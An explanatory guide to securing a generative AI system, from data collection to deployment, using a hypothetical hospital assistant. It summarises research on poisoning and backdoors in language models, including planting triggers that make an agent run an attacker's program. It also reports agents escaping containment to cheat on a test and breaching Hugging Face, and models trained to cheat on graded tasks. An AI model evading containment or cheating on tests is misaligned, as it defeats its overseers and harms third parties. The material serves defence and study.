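# Securing a generative AI system from data collection to deployment

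## What has to be protected in a generative AI system

A generative AI system produces text, images, audio or video on request. It is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that training adjusts until the model's output resembles its training data. The system also includes that data, the surrounding software, the staff and suppliers who work on it, and the service that users see. The provider, which is the organisation that builds or runs the system, has to prevent three outcomes: data reaching people who have no right to it, harm to the people the data describe, and harmful content produced by the system.

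Ordinary computer security covers much of what has to be protected in a generative AI system, because the system runs on servers that attackers can break into like any others. The model adds two new risks. It can repeat parts of its training data to a user who asks in the right way, and it can write something dangerous even when nobody has attacked it.

### From collected data to a running service

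A hypothetical hospital group wants an assistant to answer patients' questions. It adapts an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, using 10 million health web pages and 200,000 messages that patients sent to its clinics. Each message contains an average of five identifiers (names, phone numbers, dates of birth and anything else that points to a person), or about a million in total. The group hires 40 outside annotators, and the finished assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day.

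The group first collects data by copying the web pages and exporting the messages from its clinics' computers. It also inherits whatever data the makers of the open-weight model chose, which it may be unable to inspect. Software and people then desensitise the text by removing, masking or replacing identifiers and other secrets before anyone trains on it. With a million identifiers to find, they will probably miss some.

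Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and each error shifts the parameters slightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. The hospital group starts with a model that its makers have already pre-trained and continues the pre-training on its own 10 million pages.

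Annotation means adding labels, ratings or model answers to data. For example, one annotator writes an ideal reply to a patient's message, and another compares two replies and marks the better one. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, selected dataset, uses both the ideal replies and the comparisons. In the process NIST outlines, the model first learns to imitate the ideal replies. A separate reward model then learns from the comparisons to score replies roughly as the annotators would. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that its replies earn higher scores.

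At deployment, the group puts the model behind a website and adds standing instructions, a search tool for hospital documents, filters and logs. Patients' conversations and ratings then accumulate, and the group may be tempted to use them in the next round of fine-tuning, which would make deployment a source of training data. Retiring the system also requires care, because old weights may still contain recoverable data and forgotten access keys may still work.

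*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides this process much more finely, into 32 stages: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the running application. A new stage begins wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they have access to or how they get it. The model therefore separates training on example answers from training on preferences, which many engineering diagrams merge. Someone who curates example answers can plant instructions in them, whereas someone who ranks replies can corrupt the reward model.

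### Three failures

Security engineers usually work towards three aims, which are defined in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011). Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. All three matter for the hospital group, but none quite matches what it has to prevent.

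Data leakage covers any route by which data reaches someone not entitled to it, such as a stolen backup, an email to the wrong address, or the model's own reply. The first two are plain failures of confidentiality. The third is more unusual, because a patient can log in properly, ask a permitted question and receive another patient's phone number without bypassing any access control. The number can't simply be deleted from the model either, because the model may not store it as a separate record.

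A privacy breach is harm to a person through the handling of information about them, and it can happen without a leak. The US definition treats personal privacy as part of confidentiality, which is too narrow. NIST (2025), in a draft of its Privacy Framework 1.1, gives the example of smart electricity meters. The meters worked as intended and nobody stole anything, yet their detailed readings could reveal what people did at home and leave them feeling watched. With models, an outsider can do harm just by working out that a person's record was in the training data (membership inference). If the data came from a hospital, this reveals that the person was a patient. Checklists from before the current models tend to miss this kind of threat. Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PriMod4AI*, point out that LINDDUN, an established list of seven categories of privacy threat, does not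 cover membership inference or other attacks on the trained model itself.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that a privacy harm can consist entirely of lawful steps. In their hypothetical example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. The survivor talks to a chatbot about fear of the cancer returning, with its memory feature switched on, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot drafts answers that never mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as higher-risk. A reviewer who looked at any single step would find nothing wrong. One could object that the survivor read and submitted the form, but the example still shows why a hospital group can't settle the privacy question by proving that no record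 leaked.

Harmful output is content that a law, a standard or the provider's own policy forbids. If the assistant tells an honest patient to take ten times the right dose, the classic definitions of security don't cover the failure, because nobody has broken in or altered the weights and the service is still up. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth attacker goal, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its output. This covers a user who tricks an assistant into explaining how to make a poison, but not the wrong dose, because the NIST taxonomy deals only with attacks and excludes flaws such as inaccuracy. The hospital group still has to address those flaws, since a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 conversations would mean ten a day at 100,000 conversations a day.

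The failures also overlap. A reply that contains another patient's phone number is a leak and a privacy breach, and many lists include it under harmful content too.

### Safety, security and a Chinese standard

In English, "security" usually refers to protection from deliberate harm and "safety" to protection from accidents. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, and so do the Chinese generative AI standards with *anquan* in their titles.

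The main Chinese standard is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation in May 2026. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET used "safety" in most places because it considered the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. That is a judgement call, since the standard also requires providers to inspect models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and to monitor for malicious input.

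The standard covers training data, the model and the measures around the service, with rules for sources, annotators and output tests. It applies to organisations and individuals that offer generated content to the public, through a chat window or a programming interface. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use it as a reference. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which hardly describes a hospital assistant, but it also lists medical information services among the uses that need protection in proportion to their risk. A hospital group outside China is not bound by the standard but would struggle to find another checklist with as many concrete numbers. For instance, a provider that trains on what users type must give them a convenient way to refuse, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

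An appendix to GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical ones, and cover content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge and content that is merely unhelpful to the user. A wrong dose from a medical service therefore counts as a risk here, although it falls outside the NIST taxonomy. The first group includes promoting terrorism but also harming the national image, which many countries would not forbid. The word "harmful" is therefore unclear unless a provider names the list it is using.

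Two companion standards go into more detail: GB/T 45674, the *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), and GB/T 45652, the *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Both have the same issue and effective dates as the main standard. English readers have CSET's translations of the 2024 drafts. The annotation draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), sets requirements for data and tools, annotation rules, annotators and checks on their work. The training data draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), lists leakage, theft and poisoning (planting or altering data to make a model misbehave) among the risks, and covers data collection, pre-processing and use.

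*Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (CSET, December 2025) reported that neither final version was publicly available in full, so they may differ in detail from the drafts. CSET also doubted how far Chinese companies would follow the rules in their rush to release new models. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, but companies that must register their services have a practical reason to follow the main standard because it supports the government's filing and registration process.

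### How a defect travels

Suppose a patient of the hospital group wrote her phone number in a message, using words instead of digits. The desensitisation software looks for digits and misses it. An annotator sees the number but has instructions to judge only the medical advice, and passes the message. Fine-tuning then stores the number in the model's parameters. The testers ask the assistant about drugs and symptoms and find no problems. Eight months later, a stranger types the opening words of the message, and the assistant completes it, including the phone number. The error began at desensitisation, went uncorrected through annotation and testing, and caused harm in the running service, although each team could show that it had done its job.

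Deliberate defects are passed on in the same way. NIST notes attacks in which a backdoor in a pre-trained model survives both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. Batzolis and colleagues observe that a model may also behave well in tests at full numerical precision but differently after quantisation, the routine step of storing parameters with fewer digits to save memory. If the hospital group tests the model before quantising it, the results may not apply to the version that patients use. The worst place for a compromise may be the software that automates building and release. An attacker who controlled it could insert a poisoned model, alter the test records so that the model appears to pass, and disable the filters and alarms.

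Several organisations usually share the work, which makes all this harder to see. The hospital group answers to its patients for choices that the makers of the open-weight model made long before, and regulation does little to fix this. Batzolis and colleagues sorted provisions from three governance texts (a NIST risk framework, the EU AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001) by the stage at which each applies. Of the 33 provisions that belong to a particular stage, 11 apply to data and model development, and ten of those guide decisions. The 22 that apply later all require evidence such as documentation, logs and incident reports. A provider could therefore meet every later requirement even if a bad early decision had already affected the model's weights. The researchers sorted the provisions by their own reading and accept that others might assign some to neighbouring stages,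 but they expect the pattern to hold.

### Who can attack, and from where

Batzolis and colleagues distinguish four classes of attacker by the access each one has.

| Attacker | What they can reach | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Nothing directly; they act through material the provider will take in, such as public web pages or software it depends on | Someone who plants false advice on one of the 10 million pages |
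| Insiders | Internal data, labels and preference rankings, at the moment people create them | An annotator who copies patients' messages or deliberately rewards bad answers |
| Supply-chain intermediaries | Models, code libraries and updates on their way from maker to user | The site that hosts the open-weight model, or the author of a library |
| End users | The running service, through legitimate accounts | Anyone in the 100,000 daily conversations |

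The hospital's 40 annotators work for another firm but count as insiders, because insiders are defined by their access. End users already have permission to use the system, so the hospital has to rely on checking input, filtering output and limiting what the assistant may do. Once the hospital trains on conversations, end users can also add text to the training data, a route that ordinary access diagrams are likely to leave out.

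All four classes depend on a person intending to attack, so they don't fit well with a July 2026 incident that KC and colleagues discuss. During an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around the measures meant to contain them, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat on a hard test by finding its solutions elsewhere, and they retrieved a very limited amount of private information. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, but there was no attacker to classify at OpenAI. KC and colleagues would place responsibility with whoever set the purposes and means of the agents' work.

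## Choosing and recording sources of training data

The hospital group has to decide which websites to copy, which ready-made datasets to download, whether to buy data, and whether to use what patients type. Mistakes are hard to undo because removing a page's influence from a finished model is far harder than leaving the page out of the training data. The usual order is to sample a source before collecting from it, check what arrived, record the origin of each item and the permission to use it, filter the collection, and audit the result. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 gives numbers for most of these steps.

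### Sampling each source twice

Under the standard, a source is a domain name, a supplier, an open dataset or something similar. The provider takes a random sample from a source before collecting any data, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider samples the data again after collection and can't train on them if they exceed the same limit.

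The second check is needed because the copy may differ from the site that staff looked at. A health site might have sound articles but a comment section full of advertisements for fake cures, and the crawler (the program that copies pages) may have followed links into the comments.

Staff can do both checks by hand, with keywords, or with a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories). The standard sets no sample size, which is a gap. Suppose 8% of a site's pages are bad. Staff who read 100 random pages will find eight bad ones on average, but they have an 18% chance of finding five or fewer and approving the site. If they read 1,000 pages, the chance of wrongly approving the site is well below one in a thousand.

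The 5% limit also covers only 29 of the standard's 31 types of risk, leaving out the two that apply to medical and other sensitive services. A page that recommends a dangerous dose might still count as "false and harmful information", but a page of outdated advice on back pain probably wouldn't. The hospital group therefore needs its own medical criterion and a clinician to apply it. Even a clinician may pass a page that an attacker has planted and made to look ordinary.

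### Recording origin and permission

The records to keep depend on where the data came from. The middle column of this table mostly follows the 2024 draft of the companion standard on training data, and the last column gives the minimum samples for an audit under GB/T 45654-2025.

| Source | What to record | What the auditor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Dataset name, publisher, licence | 10% of the datasets, for compliance with the licence |
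| The provider's own collection | Web address, time of collection | 1,000 items for collection records, and 100 of those for material whose owner had refused collection |
| Purchased data | Dataset name, seller, contract, the seller's evidence on source, quality and safety | 10% of the transactions |
| Users' inputs | Name of the service, user's ID number, authorisation | 10% of the items, or 1,000, for authorisation |

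Every sampled item has to pass, so one missing contract is enough to fail the audit. The samples are still too small to catch rare violations reliably. Website owners can use the Robots Exclusion Protocol, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit, and the standard forbids providers to collect those pages. If the hospital's crawler had ignored the file on 1% of its 10 million pages, the group would hold 100,000 forbidden pages, and an auditor who checked 100 items would have a 37% chance of finding none of them. Software can compare every address with the site's file at the moment of collection, which takes little computation and is much less likely to miss a forbidden page.

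The draft also calls for source information to stay attached to each item as metadata. For text that another model wrote, the metadata include the model's version and the date. This information is easy to lose during processing. For example, engineers routinely delete duplicates. If the same article appeared on two sites and only one owner allowed copying, the software might keep the forbidden copy and discard the permitted one. If someone later asked the hospital to remove the article, its record would then no longer match the data.

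### Filtering and the final audit

The provider has to filter all its training data, whatever the source. For keyword filtering, the standard's assessment appendix sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords with weekly updates. This method is quick but imprecise. A list aimed at obscenity and violence will also remove pages about breast examinations and stab wounds, which a hospital wants to keep. Classifiers use more context but also make mistakes. A provider benefits from reading samples of both what the filter removed and what it kept, because the removals affect what the model can later do.

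In the audit, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of each type, and 98% must pass. The standard doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that software misses problems that people notice. If 4% of the items are bad and the software catches only half of them, 98% will pass, so the two pass marks would be equally strict.

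A 96% pass rate still allows 400,000 failing pages in the hospital group's 10 million. The collection passes if reviewers find no more than 160 bad pages in their sample of 4,000. If they find exactly 160, the 95% confidence interval for the total is about 340,000 to 460,000. The software would check one million pages and could flag 20,000, but deleting those would leave any bad pages in the nine million it hadn't checked. The 4% failure limit for the manual check is also barely stricter than the 5% limit for sources, so the collection could pass even if a filter removed very few bad pages.

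A pooled sample can also hide problems in a small, sensitive dataset, so the group's patient messages need a separate audit. The group has 10 million web pages and 200,000 patient messages, all text. A random sample of 4,000 from the combined collection would contain about 78 messages. Even if every message failed, the failures would make up just under 2% of the collection, and the group could pass both checks if the web pages were clean.

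The rules for personal information are stricter. A provider must have each person's consent or another legal ground, and sensitive personal information, which in Chinese law includes medical data, needs separate consent. Auditors check whether known personal data meets these requirements, then sample 4,000 items from the whole collection to look for personal data that nobody had noticed. A single item without consent or another legal ground is a failure. Even if the sample contains no such items, they could still make up about 0.075% of the collection, or 7,500 of the hospital's web pages. This is one reason to mask personal details even in data that has passed an audit.

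### What audits of public datasets have found

An open dataset comes with a licence from its publisher, who often had no permission from the people in the data. Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users must download the images themselves. GB/T 45654-2025 requires a provider that follows the links in a dataset to treat what it downloads as its own collection. The provider must then keep its own collection records and respect site owners' refusals, whatever the dataset's licence permits.

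Illegal material can go unnoticed in a large list of links, as happened with LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION published the dataset in 2022 with more than five billion links. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that it suspected of pointing to child sexual abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. The withdrawal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on the dataset.

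The suspected entries came to about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had roughly a one in 450 chance of including any. A percentage pass mark is unsuitable for material this rare and serious. A provider has to compare the whole dataset with lists of hashes, short digital fingerprints that identify known illegal images without anyone looking at them. This check will still miss images that aren't on any list.

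Training data collected from the web can include personal documents. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image and text pairs from the web. It examined about 0.1% of the dataset and found credit cards, passports and other identity documents, along with more than 800 job application documents such as CVs. The dataset's makers had used software to blur faces, but it missed an estimated 102 million. People who put a CV online to find work have not thereby agreed to its use for training.

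Hong and colleagues also considered who might be legally responsible under US state privacy laws and data protection laws elsewhere. They looked at obligations for developers who train on the dataset and for organisations that deploy the resulting models, which could include a hospital that has never opened the dataset. The hospital group should at least ask the makers of its open-weight model which datasets they used and record the answer, even if it is a refusal.

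### Buying the records of failed companies

As developers run short of new public text, some have turned to companies' internal records. Anna Tong's *AI's New Training Data* (Forbes, April 2026) describes one sale. The captioning company cielo24 was closing with help from SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down startups. It sold 13 years of emails, files, task records and Slack (workplace chat) messages for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to Forbes. Gizmodo's account of the Forbes report explains that developers use such records to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office work.

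Sales of startup data to AI labs grew quickly. By October, SimpleClosure's sales platform had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected around $15,000 for his company's workspace data. The same report noted that no company had published tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives, so it is hard to say how much models improve in return for the loss of privacy.

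Financially healthy companies also receive offers for their internal data. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises pitches that offered one-off fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, chats and sometimes call transcripts. These figures come from sales pitches, so sellers may receive less.

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, is one of the most active bidders, but its offers are better documented than its purchases. The Chinese news agency 财联社 (Cailianshe, 2026) reported in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* that Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chats, files and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a startup that HubSpot was about to acquire. Warmly's founder refused. Mercor told TechCrunch for *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* that a few startups' technology chiefs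 had accepted an offer from it, but it wouldn't disclose the contracts. Neither article names a company whose chats Mercor bought.

The largest known sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that shut down in May 2026. Google agreed to pay $10 million for data that included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Mercor lost the auction. 快科技 (Kuai Keji, 2026) reported in *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据 聊天记录也能成为值钱资产* that Mercor answered Google's opening bid of $5 million with $5.2 million, and offered $7 million if it could receive the raw data and anonymise them itself. A buyer that does the anonymising can read the data in full, and Mercor was apparently willing to pay $1.8 million more for that access.

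Under the original terms of the Spirit Airlines data sale, Google would have chosen and paid the firm that removed the identifiers, according to Huxiu's *Spirit Airlines破产后内部数据被Google千万美元收购用于AI训练* (2026). The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds, and 121 members of Congress criticised the sale. Google then accepted tighter terms, described in Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (2026). The sale no longer included employees' health data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identification documents. Google promised not to try to re-identify anyone, and agreed that an independent assessor, chosen together with the union, would review the data after the identifiers were removed. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November.

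An employer can argue that staff consented because they knew their work accounts belonged to the company. Staff can answer that they wrote to colleagues about shifts, illnesses and quarrels with no idea that a stranger might buy the messages. The judge found that the procedures for de-identifying and preparing the data complied with data protection law, but that doesn't establish that the employees consented. The union negotiated for flight attendants as a group, but nobody negotiated for the outsiders who had emailed the airline. Asking people individually might have been affordable, at least for recent staff, since $10 million comes to about $590 for each of the roughly 17,000 who lost their jobs.

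The remaining protection depends heavily on how well the de-identification works. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, it creates another chance to connect the details to a person. Press reports also differ on what the sale includes. The August reports by Huxiu and 快科技 indicated that it would exclude passengers' data, but Broderick (2026), in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*, listed booking and frequent-flyer information among the data sold.

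SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin points out that in Europe a company can't sell rights over data if it never had those rights, and that bankruptcy doesn't create them.

Suppose a failed telehealth company offered the hospital group its old support chats. A valid contract would show that the company agreed to the sale, but the group would also need to see what the company had told its patients and staff when they wrote the messages. Under the Chinese standard, the buyer must not use the data if the seller can't provide commitments and supporting material on the data's source, quality and safety. The buyer also has to review what the seller provides, and that should include reading a sample of the chats.

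### Training on users' conversations

In two days, the hospital's assistant will handle as many conversations as there are messages in the clinics' whole export. These conversations are attractive training data because they show what patients actually ask. The standard requires the provider to offer a convenient opt-out (within four clicks, for example) and to tell users prominently that it collects their input for training and how to stop it.

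An opt-out alone wouldn't be enough for a hospital, because the separate rule on sensitive personal information calls for consent before use, and a patient who never found the opt-out menu hasn't given it. The hospital has even less basis for training on the 200,000 older messages, because patients sent them to get medical help before the assistant existed, and permission to use a message for care doesn't automatically extend to training.

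The large chatbot companies have mostly chosen opt-outs for consumers. These were their policies in late 2025:

- Anthropic had earlier kept consumer chats out of training unless users gave permission. In August 2025 it began asking users to choose, with the switch already set to "on" in the notice to existing users. It could keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training, and normally for 30 days otherwise.
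- OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". A user who had done so could still contribute a conversation by rating a reply.
- Google used Gemini conversations while a user's activity setting was on. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google could keep the reviewed chats for up to three years, even after the user had deleted the activity.

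All three excluded business customers' data from training by default. But if a nurse pastes a patient's message into a personal chatbot account, the consumer terms apply, no matter how careful the hospital's contracts are.

If one in ten of the assistant's users opted out, the hospital group would have to keep about 10,000 conversations a day out of its next training set. The simplest way to do this is to store the user's choice with each conversation when it takes place, and to check again just before training in case it has changed. The choice covers only the person typing, so a woman who asks about her father's dementia can agree to the use of her own words but may have no right to agree on his behalf.

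## Keeping planted content out of training data

The audits in the previous section look for illegal, unlicensed or private content, and most assume that nobody is deliberately trying to evade them. An attacker who poisons the data will try to evade them, perhaps to make the hospital group's assistant recommend a certain supplement or produce nonsense whenever a patient asks about a certain vaccine. The attacker doesn't need to break into the hospital group's computers if strangers can add text to some of the 10 million pages the group will copy.

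Much of the research concerns backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, which may be just an unusual phrase. Corrupted labels and preference ratings can also create backdoors, but they enter the data later, during annotation.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Providers usually judge a model by its scores on standard sets of questions. Those questions don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model answers them as a normal model would. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters on eight such sets, and no score changed by more than one percentage point.

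Testing a model with more prompts barely improves the chance of finding a hidden trigger. A three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities, and a phrase close to the trigger usually has no effect. When Souly and colleagues used phrases that resembled the trigger, their fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, an attacker would have to plant a lot of text to affect a large model, since even 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

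The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a computing budget, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination three times. The target behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. They chose it partly because they could track it during pre-training using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant that the text had noticeably broken down.

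The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time. They got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests.

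What the study didn't establish is whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to fine-tune the models on example answers, train them on preferences, and apply reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. This produced agents that issue commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls.

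At 4 billion parameters, the attack got the agent to issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The success rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. The 32-attempt measure is reasonable for a deployed agent, which may meet the same trigger many times, but readers could easily mistake 92.7% for the chance of failure on each request.

The figure also applies only to one type of trigger, ordinary text that occurs naturally in the victim's requests. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker must put in front of the agent, for instance on a web page, the success rate fell to 10.5% within 32 attempts and 1.8% in a single attempt.

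Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, success in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The 51.9% figure is an average of runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, yet ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Ordinary tests again did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, so a tester who tried 1,000 ordinary prompts once each would probably not see the command.

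### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that larger models are no safer and that benchmark scores don't reveal the backdoor. But in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the earlier study.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, using the rare trigger after all training was finished.

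| Planted documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 (average of three runs) | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also gave 0% at all three sizes, although the same number reliably broke the models of Souly and colleagues. Document length doesn't explain the difference. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250, and still had almost no effect.

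The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Souly and colleagues looked for gibberish, a crude behaviour, at the end of pre-training. Hu and colleagues looked for one exact command after three further stages of clean training, and they cite the near-constant count of poisoned documents only for simpler behaviours.

It is still unclear whether the harder attack takes a fixed number of planted documents or a fixed share of the training data. The table doesn't resolve this because most of the low-dose results come from single runs, and the smaller models in those runs also had smaller datasets. At 1.7 billion parameters, 50,000 planted documents worked better than 500,000 did on average, which suggests that chance played a large part. Simple sabotage has succeeded with 250 documents, but a provider can't assume that 250 is the threshold for every attack.

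A third study found the opposite of Hu and colleagues' trend with model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a link between a trigger and a command, but nobody has tested the two side by side.

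### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data during fine-tuning can make poisoning much more effective. In their main experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German whenever the user's name was Michael. The planted examples were number exercises from users called Michael, with no German in them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 of these examples alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean number exercises from other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

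Their explanation is that the planted examples alone are ambiguous. The exercise and the name always appear together, so training can attach the hidden behaviour to either, and it tends to attach it to the exercise. An ordinary chat contains no number exercise, so nothing happens. The clean examples show the same exercise without the name or the behaviour, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

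$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

L is the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out, n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the planted ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the exercise and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 planted examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the constants are only illustrative, and the formula doesn't explain why a very large number of planted examples can sometimes work alone.

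The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. In one experiment, the planted examples showed an assistant cheating on graded tasks when given a trigger instruction. With that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, as scored by another model. The rate rose to 15.7% when the training mixture also included clean answers to similar tasks. Without the instruction, it stayed close to the original model's rate.

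Suppose the hospital group buys example conversations from a supplier, fine-tunes a trial model on them, and finds nothing wrong. It then mixes them with its own 200,000 patient messages, which are similar but lack the trigger. The trial would have missed a backdoor that appears only in the mixture, so the group needs to test the model trained on the final data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that distinguish one source from another before mixing, though they haven't tested this. Their language experiments only fine-tuned two small models, and unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none.

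### What a sample can find

If an attacker has planted 250 of the hospital's 10 million pages, one page in 40,000 is bad. The chance that a random check of 4,000 pages, the minimum in the Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, includes even one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{4{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

To have a 95% chance of coming across a planted page, people would have to read about 120,000 pages, which would take one person about a year of full-time work at a minute per page. They would also have to recognise the planted page when they saw it.

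The standard's automated check covers 10% of the data, which would include about 25 of the planted pages, but it helps only if the classifier recognises them. A classifier that catches one in five planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag five planted pages among 10,000 false alarms. The manual check's pass mark doesn't help either, because it allows 400,000 bad pages, 1,600 times the number planted.

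Running the classifier on every page is better, but the attacker can respond by planting more pages. The gibberish attack failed with 100 planted pages. To get down to that number, a filter has to catch 60% of the planted pages if the attacker plants 250, and 96% if the attacker plants 2,500.

Sampling works better on the patient messages because there are fewer of them. A random sample of 4,000 of the 200,000 messages has a 64% chance of including at least one planted message if there are 50, and an 84% chance if there are 90. The group's 40 annotators could also read all 200,000, at 5,000 each.

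### Snapshots, source limits and filters

When a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker can change the pages before a developer downloads them. Graf and colleagues describe earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that an outsider could buy lapsed domain names on such a list or edit Wikipedia. A verified snapshot protects against such changes. Whoever checks the pages stores a copy, or at least a hash of each one, and later users reject any page that no longer matches.

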